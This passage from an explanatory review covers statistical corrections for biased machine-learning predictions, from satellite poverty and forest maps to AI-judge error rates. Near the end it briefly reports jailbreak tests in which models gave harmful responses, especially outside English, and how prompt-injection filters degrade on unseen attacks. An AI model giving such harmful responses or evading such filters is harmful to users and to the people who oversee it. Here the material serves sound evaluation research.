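In the West African test described earlier, the standard model predicted too much forest near roads. The adversarial model's average error was close to zero at every distance from a road. It recovered the true relation between roads and forest, and its estimates were the most precise of all the methods tested. Prediction-powered inference also recovered the relation, while multiple imputation removed only part of the bias.

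Proctor and colleagues, by contrast, found that multiple imputation nearly always did better than the alternatives, including prediction-powered inference. The results may differ because their variables were continuous. The outcome in the West African test was whether a place was forested, and the usual linear version of multiple imputation suits such yes/no data poorly.

Adversarial debiasing requires a new prediction model for every research question, because a forest map trained for a study of roads may still be biased in a study of cash transfers. The method also guarantees unbiased predictions only under strong assumptions, so Gordon and colleagues recommend applying prediction-powered inference afterwards. They tested adversarial debiasing only on satellite data, but someone could in principle train an AI judge the same way, with a penalty for errors that reveal which model wrote an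 answer.

### Gold mining and deforestation

Their main application is a study by Girard, Molina-Millán and Vic (2025), which found that small-scale gold mining causes substantial deforestation in Africa. The study compared places where the geology favours gold with other places as the world gold price rose and fell. It took its deforestation figures from a widely used satellite map.

To check the map, Gordon and colleagues drew 50,000 random pixels and hand-labelled 2,000 of them. Two annotators searched historical satellite images of each pixel for the first year in which at least half of its trees were gone, and a third settled disagreements. Because deforestation is uncommon, the team chose more pixels where a preliminary model was unsure, then weighted the results to represent the whole continent.

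With the original map, the estimated effect in their pixel sample was 0.0018, with a standard error of 0.0004. The regression of the map's errors put the bias at 0.0013, but with a standard error of 0.0050, more than ten times that of the effect itself. After correction, the estimates were:

| Predictions used | Corrected effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original map | 0.00078 | −0.0070 to 0.0083 |
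| Adversarial model | 0.00068 | −0.0049 to 0.0080 |

Gordon and colleagues describe the second interval as 19% shorter than the first. The printed limits imply that it is about 16% shorter, because the first is 19% wider than the second.

Both intervals include zero and the original estimate, so the replication leaves open whether gold mining affects forests. It does show that the original study's precision depended on assuming that the map's errors were unrelated to gold. An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so narrowing the first interval enough to distinguish an effect of 0.0018 from zero would take about 18 times as many labels, or some 36,000 pixels.

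Without further correction, the adversarial predictions gave an effect of 0.0001 with a tiny standard error, which would have looked like a precise finding. But this standard error assumes a fixed prediction model, so it leaves out how much the predictions would have changed with a different set of training labels.

### Cash transfers in Togo

Corrections can do little when the predictions contain almost no information about the outcome. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) found such a case in a randomised trial of cash payments in Togo during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government and the charity GiveDirectly sent poor people in rural areas five monthly payments of about $13 to $15.50. Of the 49,083 people in the trial, 27,673 received the money straight away and the rest later.

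Before the second group had received anything, a telephone survey of 9,511 participants found small benefits. The payments raised food security by 0.06 standard deviations, mental health by 0.07 and people's view of their own economic status by 0.04. The team then tried to detect the same effects by applying machine learning to 824 measures of participants' phone use.

They did this in two ways. First, they trained models on a survey from before the payments and applied them to phone records from the payment period, which gave estimated effects of −0.003 on food security and −0.013 on perceived status. Second, they trained models on the survey from after the payments. Most of the estimates were again close to zero. The largest were 0.028 for mental health and 0.021 for access to healthcare, on which the survey had found no clear effect.

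The models in the second approach explained at most 2.6% of the variation in these outcomes. This was partly because the programme had used an earlier phone-based model to select people who looked poor, so the participants differed little in the ways that phone records can detect. Phone use is also a better guide to long-term poverty than to whether someone has had enough to eat this month.

The failure is predictable from an R² this low. If the payments affected phone use only through people's welfare, a well-calibrated prediction would shrink the effect to about R² times its true size, so a benefit of 0.06 would appear as less than 0.002. The larger estimate for mental health suggests that the payments also changed phone use directly, and 22% of the phone measures did differ between the two groups.

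Noise in the survey answers probably doesn't explain the low R². Even if half of the variation in the answers were noise, correcting for it would only raise the R² from 2.6% to 5.2%. Aiken and colleagues also doubt that noise is the explanation, because the survey was accurate enough to detect the benefits. That argument is weak, since an average over thousands of people can reveal an effect even when each person's answers are very noisy.

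PPI++ would have prevented the misleading zeros by relying almost entirely on the survey, but the phone data would have added little. With an R² of 2.6%, phone records for all 49,083 participants would improve the precision of an average about as much as 200 more interviews would.

These results do not rule out measuring a programme's effects remotely. Aiken and colleagues cite a study of one-off $1,000 payments in Kenya, where satellite images of housing gave results similar to a survey's but noisier. A payment that large can buy a new roof, which satellite images can show.

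### Drawing the trusted sample

Each method needs the trusted sample to resemble the remaining cases in a particular way:

| Method | What has to be the same in both groups |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | The true rate |
| Prediction-powered inference | The average error of the predictions |
| PPI++ | The true rate among flagged cases, and among unflagged ones |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity |
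| Multiple imputation | The relation of the truth to the prediction and the other variables in the analysis |
| Adversarial debiasing | The relation of the errors to the treatment |

A random draw from the cases being scored meets all of these conditions, apart from chance differences. Some cases can be more likely to be drawn than others, as long as the evaluator knows the probabilities and weights the results accordingly, as Gordon and colleagues did with their pixels.

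Evaluators often break these conditions to save time, for example by sending experts only the answers that the judge flagged. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 30% of the answers, and the experts would confirm that 61% of these were wrong. The evaluator would then report that about 18% of all answers were wrong, instead of 21%, because nobody checked the 70% that the judge passed.

A random sample can also stop being random if some of the cases drawn never get a label. In Togo, only 39% of the sampled phone numbers led to a usable interview. Aiken and colleagues gave more weight to respondents from groups that seldom responded, which helps only if the respondents in each group resemble the people in it who didn't respond. The same problem arises if experts skip the answers they find hardest to mark, since the judge probably makes more mistakes on those.

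A correction can lose most of its value when the trusted labels come from a different area than the data being corrected. Proctor and colleagues tested this by dividing the United States into a checkerboard, with the trusted cells in squares of one colour and the cells to be corrected in the other. When the prediction was the explanatory variable, using squares about 1,600 km wide raised the median error after multiple imputation from 2% to 24%, and the intervals contained the reference slope only about a fifth of the time. When the prediction was the outcome, the correction stopped helping once the squares were wider than about 200 km.

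Part of this loss came from including the trusted cells in the final regression, where they pulled the slope towards that of their own region. Using them only to fill in the missing values reduced the error by a third to a half and roughly doubled the share of intervals that contained the reference slope. An evaluator who borrows expert labels from another benchmark could likewise use them only to correct the judge's labels and leave them out of the final estimate, though this would not help if the judge makes different mistakes on that benchmark.

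## Correcting without new trusted labels

Prediction-powered inference and the other corrections described so far work best when someone can check a random sample of the cases being studied, but often nobody can. For a poverty map, the trusted labels usually come from a household survey. *Costing household surveys for monitoring progress toward ending extreme poverty* (Kilic, Serajuddin and colleagues, 2017) estimates that 390 surveys in the 78 poorest countries would cost $692 million, excluding technical help for the statistics offices. If the programme under study ended years ago, more money would not help, because interviewers cannot go back and see what a family owned at the time. Economic historians often have this problem, and *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (Johansen, 2026) notes that for some tasks they can only check predictions against proxies.

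New surveys have also become harder to get since the US cuts. The cancelled DHS contract was worth about $237 million over five years. According to Abdel Ghany, its cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, including some already in progress in 25 countries. The Gates Foundation provided $39 million and Bloomberg Philanthropies $4 million. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reported in May that the programme had released six datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way, but that funding was slowing. The programme has stopped its methodological research, which could have helped measure the errors in its data.

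In August 2026, the programme was still looking for new donors to take over when the emergency grants end. A United Nations task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027. Many national statistics offices could not easily take over. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, found that 45 of the 68 offices that responded had lost funding that year.

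### One map for many trials

Pettersson and colleagues propose two corrections that need no labels from the programme under study. The mapmakers measure how much their predictions shrink towards the average and publish the result with the map. Anyone who uses the map to evaluate a programme can then undo the shrinkage.

The simpler method, *linear calibration*, has three steps:

1. The mapmakers hold back some surveyed villages from training.
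2. They regress the map's predictions for these villages on the survey figures. The slope is k and the intercept is m.
3. Users replace each prediction Ŷ with (Ŷ − m)/k.

For the shrunken map described earlier, k is 0.7 and m is 15. The correction changes a village's estimate of 36 to (36 − 15)/0.7 = 30, and a programme's apparent gain of 7 points to the true gain of 7/0.7 = 10.

Real predictions also contain noise, which the division magnifies. If the map has Berkson error, the correction lowers its R² from 0.70 to 0.57. The corrected map is better for estimating a programme's effect but worse for estimating a single village's wealth. The margin of error grows in proportion to the estimate, so 7 ± 3 becomes 10 ± 4.3. An effect that was indistinguishable from zero before the correction remains so afterwards.

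Linear calibration stretches all predictions by the same factor. *Tweedie's correction*, based on a formula from 1956, can stretch some parts of the range more than others. A model that is unsure about a village pulls its prediction towards values that were common in training. The correction pushes the prediction back, away from where predictions are crowded:

corrected value = Ŷ − σ² × (slope of log p at Ŷ)

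Here p is the density of the predictions (how common each predicted value is), and σ² is the variance of the prediction errors. If the predictions follow a bell curve, this can give the same result as linear calibration. In the example with Berkson error, the predictions have a variance of 157.5 and the errors a variance of 67.5. For a prediction of 36, the slope of log p is (50 − 36)/157.5 = 0.089, so the correction lowers the prediction by 67.5 × 0.089 = 6 points, to 30.

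Pettersson and colleagues' 2025 preprint has a plus sign in this formula, which would shrink the predictions further. In the reported results the predictions spread out, so the researchers presumably subtracted the term. The density also has to be estimated from all places together. The researchers tell users to estimate it separately for treated and untreated places, but the adjustments would then average zero within each group and leave the estimated effect unchanged.

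Ratledge and colleagues (2022), who studied electrification in Uganda, instead changed how the model is trained. They sorted the training villages into fifths by true wealth and added a penalty to the usual squared error:

loss = average squared error + λ × (largest squared average error in any fifth)

The researcher chooses the weight λ here, which is unrelated to the λ of the error model. The richest fifth of villages would have a true average of 71 but average about 65 on the shrunken map, so the penalty would push the model to raise its predictions for them. Using the penalty requires retraining the model, which users of a published map usually cannot do.

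### Results against the alternatives

Pettersson and colleagues first tested the methods on simulated data with 51 different true effects. The model's predictions had an R² of about 0.5. A slope of 1 means that the estimated effects were the right size on average:

| Method | Slope of estimated on true effects | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected predictions | 0.535 | 0.48 |
| Altered training loss | 0.641 | 0.37 |
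| Prediction-powered inference, 10% fresh labels | 0.985 | 0.19 |
| Linear calibration | 1.008 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | 0.995 | 0.04 |

They then used about 69,000 DHS clusters in Africa, with wealth scored from 0 to 100. Ordinary satellite models had an R² of about 0.75 and a k of 0.79. The altered loss raised k to 0.99 but lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70.

For 29 combinations of funder and sector, such as Chinese health projects, the team compared villages in districts that had received aid with villages elsewhere. The differences are not the effects of aid, since donors did not choose districts at random. The test was whether the map could reproduce the differences found in the survey. The uncorrected map's slope was 0.958, with an average error of 0.69 points. Tweedie's correction improved these to 0.998 and 0.57. Prediction-powered inference with 10% fresh labels had a slope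 of 0.981 and an average error of 0.73, but it overtook Tweedie's correction when it had more labels. (The preprint calls the slopes correlations, but its table of effects shows that 0.958 is a slope.)

The uncorrected differences were therefore only about 4% too small, although a k of 0.79 implies 21%. Dividing them by 0.79, as linear calibration does, would have made them about 21% too large. One likely reason is that noise in the survey figures made the estimate of k too small. If the survey figures had a reliability of 0.8, a true k of 0.7 would be measured as 0.56, and the correction would turn a true 10-point effect into 12.5 points. Mapmakers can reduce this error by dividing the measured k by the reliability of the survey figures.

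Tweedie's correction has a similar weakness. The preprint's instructions are to take the noise variance from held-out villages, but its main results used the variance from the training villages, where errors are smaller because the model has partly memorised the answers. With the held-out variance, the method increasingly over-corrected as training went on. Pettersson and colleagues could see this because they had survey data for the test villages, but a user without such data would not know which variance to choose.

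### When the shrinkage changes

Both corrections assume that the predictions shrink by the same factor, with the same noise, where someone applies the correction as where the mapmakers learned it. If they do not, linear calibration gives the true effect multiplied by the ratio of the actual k to the learned one. For a true effect of 10 points and a learned k of 0.7:

| Actual k | Effect on the map | Corrected effect |
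|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 12.9 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The tests on African data could not detect this problem, because the training, calibration and test villages came from random fifths of the same surveys. When a programme covers only poor villages, k is likely to be lower, because those villages differ less in ways the model can detect. The Togolese cash programme is an extreme case. Phone data contained so little information about participants' welfare that a k learned from the whole population would have been far too high.

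A map can also detect differences between places better than changes within them. Roofs and roads built over decades help a satellite model tell rich villages from poor ones, but a year of cash payments may feed families better without changing any roof. The k for the programme's effect could be close to zero even though the k across villages is 0.8. A programme that pays for new roofs could have the opposite problem, as in the livestock example. Data from the calibration villages cannot be used to estimate the k for a programme that none of them received.

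The assumption also becomes harder to check as the last survey gets older. If the predictions for a country become a quarter less spread out over ten years, its villages may have become more equal, or the model may have become worse at distinguishing them. Mapmakers can't tell which from the predictions alone. They can, however, leave out one country or survey year at a time from the existing DHS archive and see how much k varies. If k ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 around a typical value of 0.75, a corrected effect could easily be 20% too small or too large.

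In the version published in 2026, Pettersson and colleagues also suggest applying their methods to measures produced by language models. For a judge's yes/no verdicts, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 replaces k. In the biology comparison described earlier, this quantity differed so much between the two models that no single published value could have corrected both scores.

### Inferring error rates from repeated verdicts

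An AI evaluator without trusted labels can have a judge mark each answer several times, then use a *latent class model* to estimate the judge's error rates from the repeated verdicts. The model assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the judge's verdicts on the same answer are independent, and that the judge is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

Suppose a chatbot is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. With three independent verdicts per answer, the judge accepts 44.1% of the answers three times, 18.4% twice, 17.0% once and 20.5% never. Because these four shares add up to 100%, they provide three separate pieces of information, which matches the number of unknowns: the chatbot's accuracy and the judge's two error rates. Only one solution fits a judge that is better than chance, so the evaluator can recover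 all three unknowns without knowing whether any particular answer is right.

The method fails if the judge repeats its mistakes. Suppose the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer. In all three runs, it then accepts the same 62% of answers and rejects the rest. The evaluator would conclude that the judge makes no mistakes and that the chatbot is 62% accurate. For a chatbot that is right 20% of the time, the same reasoning would give an accuracy of 34%.

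Real judges come close to this extreme. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models mark 250 responses to reasoning questions ten times each, under three prompts. On the easier of two question sets, the correlation ρ between verdicts on the same response was 0.50 to 0.93. N verdicts are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the ten verdicts were worth only 1.07 to 1.81. Further repetition would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent verdicts cannot exceed 1/ρ.

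They then fitted the standard latent class model to each of the 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set. In all 42, the 95% interval for the share of wrong responses that the judge accepted missed the share calculated from human labels. The model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, by a median of 31 percentage points.

Zhang and Martinez's improved model gives each response its own chance of acceptance and estimates ρ from the data, which generally requires at least five verdicts per response. On the easier questions, its intervals contained the human-based figure in about 90% of cases, but they were 53 points wide on average. On the harder questions, the intervals contained that figure in only 57% of cases, mainly because some judges without a reference answer accepted wrong responses at least as often as right ones.

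The improved model was also inaccurate in simulations with highly correlated verdicts. The two error rates added up to 25%, but with ten verdicts per item the model's estimate of that sum was 10 points too low at a correlation of 0.75 and 19 points too low at 0.90. Under the benchmark's original prompt, six of the seven real judges had correlations above 0.7 on the easier questions. Using several different judges might lower the correlation, but not to zero if they misjudge the same answers.

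A few trusted labels helped more than the improved model did. For judges that could barely tell right responses from wrong ones, revealing whether five to seven of the responses were right cut the error in the estimated share of right responses from 29 percentage points to 3. This overstates the benefit, because Zhang and Martinez chose the revealed responses so that the share of right ones matched the whole set, which an evaluator who doesn't know the truth could not do. The labels did not help identify which of the other responses were right.

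### When the trusted labels are wrong

People who check a judge's verdicts make mistakes too. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how these mistakes distort the judge's estimated error rates. Suppose that a chatbot gets 800 of 1,000 answers right. The human checkers accept 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while the judge again accepts 90% and 20%. If the humans and the judge make their mistakes independently, the expected counts are:

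| | Humans mark right | Humans mark wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 688 | 72 |
| Judge rejects | 92 | 148 |

An evaluator who trusted the human labels would conclude that the judge accepts 33% of wrong answers (72 of 220), when the true rate is 20%. Half of those 72 are right answers that the humans rejected by mistake.

Because the judge looks worse than it is, the Rogan-Gladen correction is too strong, much as survey noise makes linear calibration too strong. The corrected estimate of this chatbot's accuracy is 78%, close to the true 80%. But if the evaluator reuses the same error rates for a chatbot that is truly 50% accurate, the correction gives 40%, while the human checkers' labels would have given 52.5%.

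If the evaluator knows the humans' error rates, Choi and colleagues' matrix correction can recover the judge's true ones. Let A be the number of right answers that the judge accepts and B the number of wrong ones. Then

688 = 0.95A + 0.10B

72 = 0.05A + 0.90B

The four coefficients form the matrix of human error rates, and inverting it gives A = 720 and B = 40. Similarly correcting the humans' total of 780 gives (0.78 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 80% right answers. The judge therefore accepts 720 of 800 right answers (90%) and 40 of 200 wrong ones (20%), which are the correct rates.

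The matrix correction fails if the humans and the judge make mistakes on the same answers. Suppose the 20 wrong answers accepted by the humans are all among the 40 accepted by the judge. The top row of the table becomes 704 and 56. The judge then appears to accept 25% of wrong answers before the correction, which is not far from the true 20%. The correction lowers the estimate to 11%, just over half the true rate, and so makes the judge look more reliable than it is.

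The evaluator also has to estimate the humans' error rates, usually from a set of answers that a more careful panel has settled. If that set contains 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the chatbot's corrected accuracy has a standard error of at least 2.2 points, however many other answers the ordinary checkers mark. Without such a set, one human label per answer is not enough to determine the chatbot's accuracy. A result of 78% could come from perfect checkers and a chatbot that is 78% accurate, or from the checkers in this example and a chatbot that is 80% accurate. Choi and colleagues derived the correction mathematically but tested their wider framework on benchmarks with answer keys, so they have not shown how well the correction works with real human mistakes.

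## Judging a model by the decisions it leads to

The corrections described so far make a score, an average or an estimated effect more accurate. But a government usually wants a poverty map so that it can decide which places should receive aid. A 20-point error lowers R² by the same amount wherever it occurs, but it changes the list of recipients only if it moves a place across the cut-off.

### Exclusion and inclusion errors

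Suppose ten villages have true wealth of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and a programme can afford to help the poorest four. Two maps each give the correct wealth for six villages and are off by 20 points for the other four. The first map swaps the villages at 70 and 80 with those at 90 and 100. The second swaps the villages at 30 and 40 with those at 50 and 60. Both maps have an R² of 0.81. The programme would choose the right four villages using the first map, but using the second it would choose those with true wealth of 10, 20, 50 and 60.

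*Exclusion error* is the share of eligible places or people that a programme leaves out. *Inclusion error* is the share of those it selects that are ineligible. Both are zero with the first map and 50% with the second. The two errors are equal when the budget covers exactly as many places as are eligible, because each eligible place left out is replaced by an ineligible one. Many studies report *recall*, the share of eligible places selected, which is 100% minus the exclusion error.

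A third map that adds 20 points to every village has an R² of only 0.52, but it ranks the villages correctly, so a programme using it picks the right four. If the programme instead helped every village below a fixed line of 45, it would leave out the villages at 30 and 40, giving an exclusion error of 50% and an inclusion error of zero. An evaluator therefore needs to know the programme's rule before choosing a measure.

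### Town and country

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, simulated aid programmes in ten countries. They trained a satellite model on three-quarters of each country's surveyed regions, used it to find the poorest fifth of the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. They then did the same for urban and rural regions separately. The ranges across the ten countries were:

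| | Whole country | Urban regions only | Rural regions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with surveyed wealth | 0.71–0.83 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.40–0.82 |
| Share of the poorest fifth found | 54–71% | 46–65% | 38–73% |

Much of the maps' national accuracy comes from distinguishing towns from countryside, which is easy to do from space and is a fairly good guide to wealth in most of these countries. That distinction doesn't help an agency find the poorest neighbourhoods within a city, so a map's national score could badly mislead an agency with that goal.

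The errors also shifted aid from rural to urban areas. In eight countries, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points less than they would have if the programme had used the survey figures. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock attribute this mainly to predictions shrinking towards the average. But shrinking every prediction by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged, so noise must also contribute. Noise pushes some of the poorest places above the cut-off, and less poor places, which are more often urban, receive the aid instead. When the team added random noise to the survey figures, rural areas usually received less too.

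In the United States and the Philippines, rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much. Random noise had the opposite effect there, so it cannot explain the excess. The models probably learned to associate built-up places with wealth and so missed poor urban neighbourhoods.

Setting separate quotas for urban and rural regions, based on the training data, brought the split close to the correct one. Quotas fix how many rural regions receive aid, but the wrong ones may still be chosen. They also require reliable records of which regions are urban, and they did not help when the team used satellite predictions instead.

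### The poorest quarter of Sri Lanka

Algama and colleagues evaluated their poverty map by how well it would direct aid. The map combines phone records with satellite data to cover Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions. For a programme that could reach a quarter of the divisions, their best models identified 83.0% of the poorest quarter, compared with 45.0% from picking the divisions with the dimmest night lights and an expected 25% from picking at random. Targeting is harder for a smaller programme, and the share found was 55% for the poorest 100 divisions.

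These results come from tests that held back whole districts, each containing many divisions. When the team held back individual divisions at random, recall rose by 4.1 percentage points, to 87.0%. Neighbouring divisions tend to be similarly poor and may share a phone mast, so a model can do well on a division partly because it trained on the one beside it. A random split is a fair test for filling gaps between surveyed divisions, but it overstates how well a model will do in new areas.

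Holding back a whole province was a harder test. In the Western Province, which includes the rich coastal corridor, the model found 94% of the poorest quarter. In the Northern Province, which was badly affected by the civil war, it found 46%. The officials who most need to know about this failure would not see it in a national average.

"Poorest" here means poorest on a census asset index. Algama and colleagues compared the index with official estimates of consumption poverty for 331 larger districts. Of the 25 districts poorest by consumption, the index picked out 17, so even a perfect map of the index would miss the other eight. The true overlap may be smaller, because the consumption estimates partly rely on the same census.

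The index also provides little information about urban poverty. All 1,925 divisions the team labelled as poor for training were rural, so the models had no examples of poor urban divisions. The recall figures weight every division equally, so they do not measure how many poor people a programme would reach.

### Cash aid in Togo

Novissi, the Togolese cash programme described earlier, first paid informal workers around the capital, then used predictions to choose rural recipients. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-step solution. A satellite map identified the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. A model trained on a telephone survey then ranked phone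 users in those cantons by poverty, which it estimated from their calling patterns. The budget covered the 29% ranked poorest.

The team compared the phone model's exclusion error with that of other rules, both for the rural programme and for a simulated national one:

| Rule for choosing recipients | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Best occupation rule | 59% | 48% |
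| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Original rule (informal workers) | 78% | 76% |
| Proxy means test | – | 37% |

The phone model did best of the rules available for the rural programme, but it still missed more than half of the poorest people. Its lead also depends on an imperfect measure of poverty. The telephone survey did not measure consumption, so the rural figures identify the poor with a *proxy means test*, a formula that estimates consumption from easily observed facts about a household. This formula explains about 48% of the variation in consumption, and the phone model was also trained on its estimates. In the national simulation, which used measured consumption, the phone model led the poorest-cantons rule by only 2 points.

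The phone model's precision also fell by 10–14% when the model or its phone data were about 18 months old, almost as much as its original advantage over the geographic rules.

Testing the model alone also leaves out people who never registered. About 40% of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72% of attempts succeeded, so about 29% of voters registered. If registration had been unrelated to poverty and to the model's errors, about 14% of the poorest voters would have received money. Better publicity might therefore have helped more of them than a better model would have. Lack of a phone was another barrier, especially for rural women, since 33% of them had one, compared with 71% of rural men. GiveDirectly reports the same problem in a later programme that it ran entirely remotely in Bangladesh.

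A less accurate method can be the better choice, because money spent on finding poor people is no longer available to help them. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* compares methods in Bangladesh and Togo. Proxy means tests were the most accurate, but phone-based targeting was more cost-effective when the budget was small relative to the number of households to screen. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) similarly argues that screening more people can be more valuable than improving predictions.

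### Surveying only where the map is unsure

A programme can also combine predictions and surveys, using predictions where they are clear and surveys where they are not. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Beyond Point Predictions* after finding how uncertain a good map can be. Their satellite model of African neighbourhoods had an R² of 0.75 on a wealth scale from 0 to 100, but its ranges needed a median width of 28.7 points to contain the surveyed value 90% of the time. A range that wide, centred on the average, covers about 40% of the surveyed neighbourhoods. With a poverty line of 20 points, the model's best estimates put 20% of poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13% of the others below it.

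The method is called Screen And Follow up with Error control (SAFE). It works as follows:

1. The model estimates a range of plausible wealth for each neighbourhood.
2. The programme takes a survey that the model has not trained on and picks out the neighbourhoods below the poverty line. It sets a screening cut-off that would wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of them, such as 5%.
3. It screens out all neighbourhoods above the cut-off.
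4. It gives aid directly to neighbourhoods that are clearly below the poverty line and surveys the remaining ones, giving aid to those that turn out to be eligible.

Suppose the survey contains 250 eligible neighbourhoods. SAFE sorts them by the low end of their estimated ranges and puts the cut-off at the 239th, so that 11 (4.4%) lie above it. The margin below 5% allows for chance in the survey sample. SAFE then chooses the boundary between giving and surveying that leaves the most money for each eligible neighbourhood.

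In simulations for 17 countries, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood, on average, than either surveying everywhere or dividing the money equally. However, the budget in these simulations was exactly the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so a full survey would have left nothing to give away. With a budget ten times larger, a full survey would use only a tenth of the money, so SAFE could save a much smaller share of the budget.

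The limit on exclusion depends on three assumptions about the survey. First, the surveyed neighbourhoods have to resemble those where the programme will operate, as a random sample of them would. Neighbourhoods surveyed in another country or an earlier decade may not resemble them.

Second, SAFE treats a neighbourhood's surveyed status as its true status, even though it is based on an average over at most a few dozen households. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022), which studies SAFE's family of methods, finds that noisy labels usually make the limits too cautious, with some exceptions. That is reassuring about the screening step, but it does not cover mistakes in the follow-up surveys. Suppose SAFE screens out 5% of eligible neighbourhoods and surveys half of all eligible ones, and the surveys wrongly put a tenth of those surveyed above the line. Another 5% of eligible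 neighbourhoods then lose their aid, which doubles the exclusion error to 10%. Also, since the surveys measure assets, the limit does not apply to consumption poverty.

Third, the limit applies to the whole population, not to each group within it. If 80% of eligible neighbourhoods are rural, SAFE could exclude 2% of the rural ones and 17% of the urban ones and still meet a 5% limit. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues suggest setting a separate cut-off for each group, which requires enough survey data on each group.

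Deferring uncertain cases avoids few measurements if the predictions carry almost no information about the decision. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, tried a similar procedure on materials. They used predictions of a material's formation energy, which relates to its stability, to decide whether its band gap, an electronic property, was above a threshold. Acting on the predictions alone gave the wrong answer for 20.3% of materials. Deferring uncertain cases cut this to 0.13%, but required measuring about 97.5% of the materials.

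### Thresholds, languages and familiar test items in AI evaluation

AI developers face the same two errors when they decide which version of a model to release: they can reject a good version or release a bad one. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculates an example with 500 versions, only 10 of them acceptable. Each of 12 tests passes a bad version 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time. The developer releases only versions that pass all 12. If the tests' errors are mildly correlated (0.2 in the paper's statistical model), 94% of the released versions are good, but the rule rejects 38% of the good ones. If the correlation is 0.4, only 62% of the released versions are good, because a bad version that passes one test is then likely to pass the others. Passing all 12 is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

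The right threshold also depends on how much harm each error would do. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends releasing a model only if the probability that it is unsafe times the harm from an unsafe release is no greater than the probability that it is safe times the harm from a needless delay. If an unsafe release is 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, the odds that the model is unsafe must be no higher than 1 to 100. The paper calculates that, starting from even odds, meeting this limit takes at least 915 tests without a failure if an unsafe model would fail 1% of the time, and 92,097 if it would fail 0.01% of the time.

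A single pass mark can hide a model's failures for one group of users, just as a national score can hide a poverty map's errors in one region. If 90% of a test's prompts are in English and 10% are in Japanese, a chatbot that responds safely to 95% of the English prompts but only 50% of the Japanese ones scores 90.5% overall. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), on the accuracy requirement in the EU's AI Act, lists among the choices developers have to make whether every relevant subgroup must pass.

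*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how government AI institutes tested two older open-weight models in ten languages. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. When testers tried to trick the models into breaking their rules, at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The AI judge's errors also varied by language. It disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in English. Its most common error was accepting a response that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. Most languages had few annotators, so some of the disagreement may be human error.

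Comparisons between languages can also be misleading if the judge changes. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that eight of ten models gave fewer safe responses in Southeast Asian languages than in English. For prompts about local culture, however, it used one judge for English and another for the other languages, so part of that gap may reflect a difference in the judges' strictness.

The problem with Sri Lanka's random splits also arises with safety filters. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a classifier ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When the test prompts came from a dataset it had not seen, this fell to 91.2%, so it got about 22 times as many pairs wrong. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or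 entirely harmless, so a classifier could often get the right answer just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a larger drop for a filter that detects instructions hidden in text. The filter's accuracy was 100% on a random split, where 70% of the test items shared their first 50 characters with a training item. It fell to 75.5% when most of the test attacks were of types left out of training. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that no split is right for every purpose. A random split suits a filter that will face attacks like those in its training data, but attackers who learn that a filter blocks one method will try another.

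## Whether the corrections hold in AI safety evaluation

Most of the evidence that the corrections work comes from studies of forests, wealth and multiple-choice questions, where the outcome is fairly common and someone can check it. Safety evaluators often want to know how frequently a model does something rare, and whether it would do the same when nobody is testing it. Economists have faced versions of these problems, but AI evaluators have tried only some of the economists' solutions.

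### What carries over

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is unbiased at any sample size if the labelled cases are a random draw from the cases to be scored. This holds even if the judge is inaccurate. Suppose 8% of a model's replies are harmful and the judge flags replies by tossing a coin. The judge flags 50% of all replies, and in the labelled sample it overstates the harmful rate by 42 points on average. Subtracting 42 from 50 gives the correct rate of 8%. Individual estimates would be noisy but right on average. The same proof applies to labels for forest cover and labels for instructions for making a weapon.

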